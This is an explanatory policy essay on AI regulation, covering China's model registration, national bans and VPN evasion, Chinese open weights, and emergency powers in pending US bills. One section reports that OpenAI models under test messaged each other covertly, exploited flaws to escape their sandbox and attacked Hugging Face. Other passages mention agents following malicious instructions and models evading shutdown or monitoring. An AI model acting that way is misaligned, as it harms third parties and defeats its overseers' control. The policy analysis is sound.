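Nearly all of this concerns what a chatbot tells the public. The 2024 standard sets no pass mark for whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, breaks into computers or evades human control. American and British government testers look for risks much closer to these. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese developer can train a very capable model and use it internally without registering it under these rules.

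### What registration gives the Chinese state

The fines are modest for large technology companies. The Interim Measures mostly rely on penalties in other laws. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 raised its largest fines to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, although serious violations of the privacy law can bring fines of up to 5% of turnover. Where no other law applies, officials can warn a company, order it to correct the problem and, if it refuses or the case is serious, suspend the service.

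Registration matters more than any of these penalties, because an unregistered company can't legally offer its service to the public. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which normally means filing information for the record. It isn't formally a licence, but it works as one because companies wait for it before releasing their products. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Several competitors opened theirs at about the same time. The timing suggests that Baidu was waiting for officials, though the rules didn't cause all of its delay.

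Before each launch, the state also sees where the training data came from, which words the company blocks and how the model answers hard questions. The American government got comparable access to new models only by agreement. Companies that build on other people's models must use registered ones, which keeps American models out of public Chinese products. Chinese developers can't leave as easily as OpenAI could have left Italy, because their staff, offices and most of their customers are in China.

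These controls also have drawbacks for China. Engineers spend time on political filters when they could be making models better or safer, and months of waiting are harder on small companies than on large ones. The government seems to think that controlling what chatbots tell people is worth these drawbacks.

### How users get round a ban

A government usually blocks a website by telling internet providers not to connect people to it. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around this by sending a user's traffic through another country, such as Switzerland, so that the user appears to be there. Many people in China reach ChatGPT this way.

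Italians did the same when their country banned ChatGPT in 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the work that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries did on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Searches for tools to bypass blocks rose sharply, as did use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is. Some programmers may have learned to manage without ChatGPT, but the searches suggest that many regained access to it.

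Evasion weakens a ban's protection of users more than it weakens the regulator's leverage over the company. A programmer who reached ChatGPT through a VPN was still giving personal data to OpenAI, which the Garante wanted to stop. But OpenAI couldn't build a business in Italy on customers who had to hide their location, so it still had a reason to negotiate. A free service such as DeepSeek loses less from a ban, and almost nothing if its Italian users keep logging in through its website.

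### Published weights and the American debate

A ban has even less effect on a model whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. Once people have copied the weights, neither the developer nor any government can recall them, and the model can run on a private computer without an internet connection.

This has been the main practical difficulty in the American debate over banning Chinese models, which was still going on in 2026. Early in 2025, several states and agencies banned DeepSeek's app from government devices. Such a ban is easy to enforce because the government manages the devices, and it stops officials from sending data to China. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader measure, a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Critics pointed out that someone who downloaded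 a Chinese model might risk prison under the bill.

Besides data, supporters of a ban worry that the weights might contain a hidden flaw that an attacker could exploit. They also worry about the models repeating some of the Chinese government's positions. In September 2025 CAISI reported that AI agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow an attacker's malicious instructions. This is a good reason for a bank not to use that model, but a weaker reason for the law to stop a researcher from studying it.

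A broad ban on Chinese models would stop large cloud companies from offering them and listed companies from using them, because these companies have lawyers and a lot to lose. But a criminal who wanted a model for hacking would keep his copy. American companies could also find it hard to prove where a model came from, since developers often retrain a downloaded model and release it under a new name. In February 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. This example also shows the limits of China's registration system, which can control a registered chatbot but not what foreigners do with the underlying model's weights.

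A ban would also give Washington little leverage over the developers. DeepSeek earns nothing when an American start-up runs its free model on rented American computers, so it would lose little revenue if the start-up had to stop. Most of the immediate cost would fall on American users. In October 2025 Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for its customer service agent. If Congress banned Qwen, Airbnb would have to pay for a replacement, while Alibaba would mainly lose influence and perhaps some future customers. A ban on paid services would hurt the Chinese companies more, but American companies find the free weights hardest to replace at the same price.

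### What each government obtained

| Government and company | What the company gave | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, OpenAI | Privacy notices, ways to opt out, a question about age | Low, including a month without a small market |
| Italy, DeepSeek | Removal of the app, then warnings in Italian | Very low |
| Indonesia and Malaysia, X and xAI | Written promises and stricter image filters | Low, since X had already announced the main filter |
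| China, its own developers | A launch date that depends on officials, and censored answers | High, and repeated with new services |

Italy, Indonesia and Malaysia all asked for changes that a company could make cheaply to a finished product, which helps explain why they succeeded even though companies had so little revenue at stake.

China obtained a much bigger concession, control over when companies release their products, and has used it mainly to control speech. Adding a test for help with biological weapons would be fairly simple, because companies already submit their models and wait for approval. It would be harder to cover models that they never offer to the public.

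## Powers that have to exist before an emergency

In the best-known AI accident of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI had never offered the main model involved to the public. No American or European authority had a power written for such an event that would have let it inspect that model or switch it off that week. The two companies had to deal with the breach themselves.

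### How the models got out

During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their sandbox, an environment separated from the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require a model to turn a real software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

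There had been warning signs for two months. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the models unexpectedly began sending each other messages in May through Artifactory, a program for storing software packages. In early July they compromised the program and caused an outage. Then they found another, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. An unreleased research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

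Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that the model was its own. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent". OpenAI told European officials before it told the public, but it is unclear when American officials first learned of the breach. Anthropic's four similar cases and Meta's disclosures suggest that the problem went beyond one careless company.

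### What governments could have done that week

Officials in Washington could have asked OpenAI for access under its voluntary testing agreement. They could also have stretched export law, as they had in June, but an export order would have kept OpenAI's foreign staff away from the research model while letting American staff keep running it. The FBI could have investigated, but the main federal hacking law generally applies to people who break into a computer intentionally, and prosecutors would have struggled to show that anyone at OpenAI meant this to happen. The FTC could have demanded documents, but only to enforce consumer and competition laws.

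California's SB 53, a law written for frontier models and in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. If OpenAI discovered its role only on the day that role became public, it had until 5 August to report.

SB 53 may not have required a report. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or injury. The closest trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that its models had exploited faulty software and hadn't deceived anyone. Even if the law did apply, California could only have sought a penalty for a missing report and couldn't have ordered OpenAI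 to stop the tests.

New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline but doesn't take effect until January 2027. In the EU, developers already had legal duties, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
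| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Power to stop a model | None | None |

Both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. For the hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $1 million penalty is about ten minutes' revenue. The penalty wouldn't change a decision about a launch, but it may still matter, because a finding that a company had hidden an accident would damage its reputation and help anyone suing it.

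### What each tool needs

The table lists what six common enforcement tools require. The times are rough estimates based on how long comparable laws and public bodies took to set up.

| Tool | Legal basis | Staff and technical access | Evidence needed to use it | Time to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | A duty, a trigger and a deadline | A few analysts and a secure channel | None, since the company must come forward | 3–12 months after the law passes |
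| Information demands | A power to compel answers | Lawyers, and engineers who know what to ask | A reason to suspect a problem | 6–12 months |
| Inspection | A right to see logs and run the model | Engineers with clearances and secure computers | Usually, some sign that documents aren't enough | 2 years or more |
| Daily fines | A clear duty, a maximum and an appeal | Lawyers and technical witnesses | Proof of a violation | 1–2 years |
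| Suspension or recall | A trigger, limits and a way to lift the order | An expert team on call, and a company able to switch off parts of a service | Proof of danger | 1–3 years |
| Whistleblower protection | A ban on retaliation | An office that can handle secrets | An employee's reasonable belief | 3–12 months |

Without a reporting duty, officials learn of an accident only when the company or a victim decides to tell them. The hardest part of designing that duty is deciding which incidents it should cover. If companies must report only injuries, officials won't hear about warnings such as the outage in early July. If companies must report every odd thing a model does, they will send thousands of reports, and the few analysts won't find the important ones. A sensible compromise would require a report whenever a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, whether or not anyone is harmed.

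Demands for information work better when officials already know something about the company. The Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made developers of the most advanced models regularly report their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. The legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) estimate in *Radical Optionality* that the rule would have meant about five companies each sending one email every few months. The government abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Officials who had been reading those reports for a year would have had a much better idea of what to ask OpenAI in July.

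Inspection takes longest to prepare because it depends on scarce experts, and a government without them has to accept the company's version of events. To check OpenAI's account, an inspector would need the agents' logs, a copy of the research model set up as it was during the test, and somewhere to run it without letting it escape again. Few people outside the leading companies could do this, and a developer may pay them many times a government salary. Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. This would be quicker than hiring, but many of those experts would work for the company under inspection or one of its rivals, so the government would need to set conflict-of-interest rules beforehand.

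Daily fines put pressure on a stalling company, but the invented developer could ignore a demand for documents and pay $1 million a day for nearly three years before the fines reached the $1 billion that a delayed launch would cost it. An order to withdraw a popular model needs a larger penalty. If the model brings in $20 billion a year, the company loses about $55 million for each day it obeys, so a fine of $20 million a day would be cheaper than complying. Such an order therefore depends on criminal penalties or a court injunction as well as fines.

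A suspension also depends on the company having prepared for it. Anthropic withdrew Fable from everybody in June because it couldn't tell Americans from foreigners. A company that can cut off a single account, disable one ability or switch customers to an older model gives officials milder options. For example, the company could block requests to write attack code while a hospital kept using the scheduling software it had built on the model. A government with no power of suspension must ask the company to act voluntarily or stretch another law to cover the case.

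Whistleblower protection is the cheapest of the six tools, but Winter and Bullock point out two gaps in American law. California's general protections cover employees who report that a law was broken, but a dangerous model may not break any law. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risk, but only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" it. An engineer on another team who noticed the models' messages in May might have had no protection under either.

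Senator Chuck Grassley's bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect whistleblowers who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security. The EU extended its whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the AI Act in August 2026, but these protections don't generally cover reports of dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

### Two House bills in one week

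Members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills on frontier models on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, but work on both had begun earlier. The text of one is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. The other grew out of a draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described in June.

The FRONTIER Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the broader of the two. It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that the pair's earlier draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the new bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. One of those three is "loss of control" of a model, so OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report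 the July breach.

Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of one incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence, but the order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only with a new finding.

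This would be much more precise than the June order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would allow an order to cover particular people, purposes or means of access, and would require it to describe what, if anything, the company could do to end the danger. The bill would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could still issue another improvised order, though, by invoking export law and giving a different reason, such as foreign military use.

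The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Lieu believes the bill is needed to prevent AI from causing "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would require large developers to be able to shut down a model, stop it from answering or suspend individual accounts. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so, and developers that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

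Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department could act only after finding that a "covered incident" had already happened. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, concealing its actions from monitoring, pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. But the definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's models were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. A court might decide that actions outside the sandbox weren't part of the test, but OpenAI's lawyers would have a good argument that the department had no power to act.

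The FRONTIER Act does cover internal testing, but to act under it, the secretary would have needed evidence that the research model might soon cause a disaster far larger than the Hugging Face breach. The breach could have supported that finding, because it showed that the model could attack real companies without being told to. But the finding would have required a quick technical judgement, and the bill's new Under Secretary for AI Security would still have needed staff to make it.

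### Who could stop a release

Bills in the Senate have made less progress. In mid-September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, as the Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Meanwhile, negotiators from both parties were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that a bill might not appear before the November election.

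On the same day, a Republican objection blocked another AI safety bill in the Senate. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it* (Belmore, 2026) links the bill to Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat. It was most likely the one he had written with Senator Brian Schatz. Kennedy's separate bill had failed in a similar way less than two weeks earlier.

Warner has written another bill, the Secure AI Act. King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* explains that it would require developers to give federal testers access to their frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency would offer guidance, but the company would decide whether to follow it and when to launch. The bill would give the government the evidence it needs for an emergency order, but not the power to issue one.

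Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one in Congress.

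| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they must show | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | As soon as the company receives the order | Hearing, then two levels of courts; expires after 45 or 90 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary | An incident has already occurred | "As soon as practicable" | Department reconsiders within five days of a petition, then an appeals court; no expiry date |
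| Secure AI Act | Nobody | – | – | – |
| Anthropic's bill | A court, at the government's request | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the judge rules | The judge decides first |

Anthropic's bill would send officials to court first, which gives developers the best protection from a hostile administration. This would also suit Anthropic, after its experience in June. The process needn't be slow, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two, but the government would have to bring them evidence. In the week of the Hugging Face breach, the government had no inspectors or reports of its own, so it could have offered a judge little more than the two companies' public statements. The requirement therefore works only if officials can already collect evidence quickly.

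The AI Kill Switch Act is the weakest of the three stopping powers for preventing a first disaster, because it can't block a launch before something has gone wrong, though it could still prevent a second disaster. Of these proposals, only the FRONTIER Act would let officials act before an incident without first going to a judge.

### Overriding the states

Congress might remove existing powers before it creates new ones. In June 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, until the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and the Senate negotiators' draft would also have overridden state laws. Anthropic's bill would override some state laws,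 though the company has said the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten.

The FRONTIER Act's override is narrower. It would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The Act's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how businesses use AI.

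Developers have a fair case for a single set of rules. The state laws already resemble each other, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the earlier federal draft closely followed them. Filing nearly the same report in three formats adds little safety. The FRONTIER Act would also be stricter than SB 53 in some respects, with a shorter deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continues.

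Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, and many other organisations asked Senate leaders in September to treat federal rules as a minimum that states could exceed. Winter and Bullock would accept a federal override, but only once Congress had decided what should replace the state law. They note that only 27 bills became law in 2023, so a mistaken override might last for years.

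Even a good federal law can leave a gap if it overrides state law before its own requirements are working. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to set up incident reporting and gives developers a year to publish their frameworks. If the override took effect as soon as the president signed the bill, California's reporting duty could disappear up to six months before the federal one was ready. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent was working.

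### The case for building powers early

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now but spend heavily on being able to regulate later, a strategy they call radical optionality. They assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what dangers and benefits it will bring, that a technology with major military uses will inevitably need some oversight, and that building competent institutions takes years. A government that waits for certainty would have to act in a hurry, with poor information and too few experts.

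The strategy is radical mainly in how much money it would commit. Its proponents think a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could still be worth paying for, because the remaining 5% might improve how society handles the most important invention in history. The argument is reasonable for money, but weaker for political effort and expert staff, which are limited. An agency that assigns its few good engineers to unlikely problems has fewer to work on likely ones.

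Events in the summer of 2026 support their claim about lead times. The first warning sign from OpenAI's models came in May, and the models broke into Hugging Face in July. In that time, governments could have passed a law and built a working team for hardly any of the tools in the table above. Officials could have used reports, whistleblower protections and trained inspectors only if these were already in place.

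Winter and Bullock deliberately leave wider emergency powers off their list. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as an example of officials apparently abusing such powers, though they concede that a government might need to take the same actions in a real emergency. Their essay therefore strongly supports reports, testing and hiring, but only indirectly supports the FRONTIER Act's suspension orders. It does explain why those orders would be safer if a well-informed agency issued them.

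### Three objections

Officials might use new powers simply because they have them. Winter and Bullock reply that reports and tests are hard to abuse and that elected politicians should supervise regulators. Their argument is fairly persuasive for information gathering, but less so for a shutdown power, since the politician in charge may be the one abusing it. But the Commerce Department's improvised order in June showed that officials without a suitable power may use a worse one. A clear statute could restrain them if it also ruled out the alternatives. The FRONTIER Act only partly rules them out.

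New rules might also entrench the largest companies, because a firm with thousands of staff can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than a start-up can. The federal bills deal with this by exempting smaller firms. The AI Kill Switch Act covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to hire a licensed verifier only if, over three years, its revenue exceeds $5 billion and it spends at least $10 billion on AI.

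These thresholds would put most of the cost on the leading companies. But a research company with no product to sell wouldn't have enough revenue for the FRONTIER Act to require it to publish a framework, however much it spent on training. The emergency power would still apply if its model was big enough, but officials would know much less about the company.

The objection that lawmakers don't yet understand the risk is stronger. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill*, agrees with Paul that Congress should understand AI regulation better before it passes such a law. Congress has regulated too early before. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 law on home taping that personal computers made obsolete almost at once.

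They also recommend letting an agency update the definition of which models a law covers. They cite California's SB 1047, whose vetoed text covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million, so a fixed threshold would have missed it.

The AI Kill Switch Act also starts at $100 million of computing, but it requires the department to revise its definitions every year. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. This reassures small companies, but officials couldn't extend the law to a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. Congress could let officials lower a threshold when tests show that a smaller model has the same dangerous abilities as a covered one.

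### How well the safeguards would work

The bills' main safeguards are disclosure, court review and expiry dates. Each would improve on the June order but would be less effective than it may seem.

Under both House bills, Congress would learn of every emergency order, and the FRONTIER Act would also require the secretary to give the company reasons. Neither bill clearly requires officials to give the public the same information, and the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt what companies submit from freedom of information requests. Officials could at least publish their reasons once the company had fixed the flaw, so that outsiders could see whether officials treated rival companies alike.

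Judicial review may come too late. The D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's designation, while a provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act would last 135 days in total. A company challenging such an order might never get a ruling, because the order would expire first. The bill's expedited hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, would therefore matter more in practice than the right to go to court. Even a quick ruling might not help the company much, because judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

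An expiry date at least forces officials to decide again whether an order is needed. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, an order could continue until the department lifted it or a court struck it down. But frontier models go out of date so quickly that even a 45-day order could take up a large part of a model's useful life. A shorter first order, perhaps of seven days, would give officials time to test the model and would do less harm if they were wrong.

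The FRONTIER Act's biggest weakness is that it leaves the decision to one politician, the commerce secretary. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that person and can ignore the advice. The secretary has to prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published relevant test methods, so a department that published none could issue an order without one. Congress could instead require government testers to write an assessment within a few days of any provisional order, with the order ending automatically if they found no serious danger.
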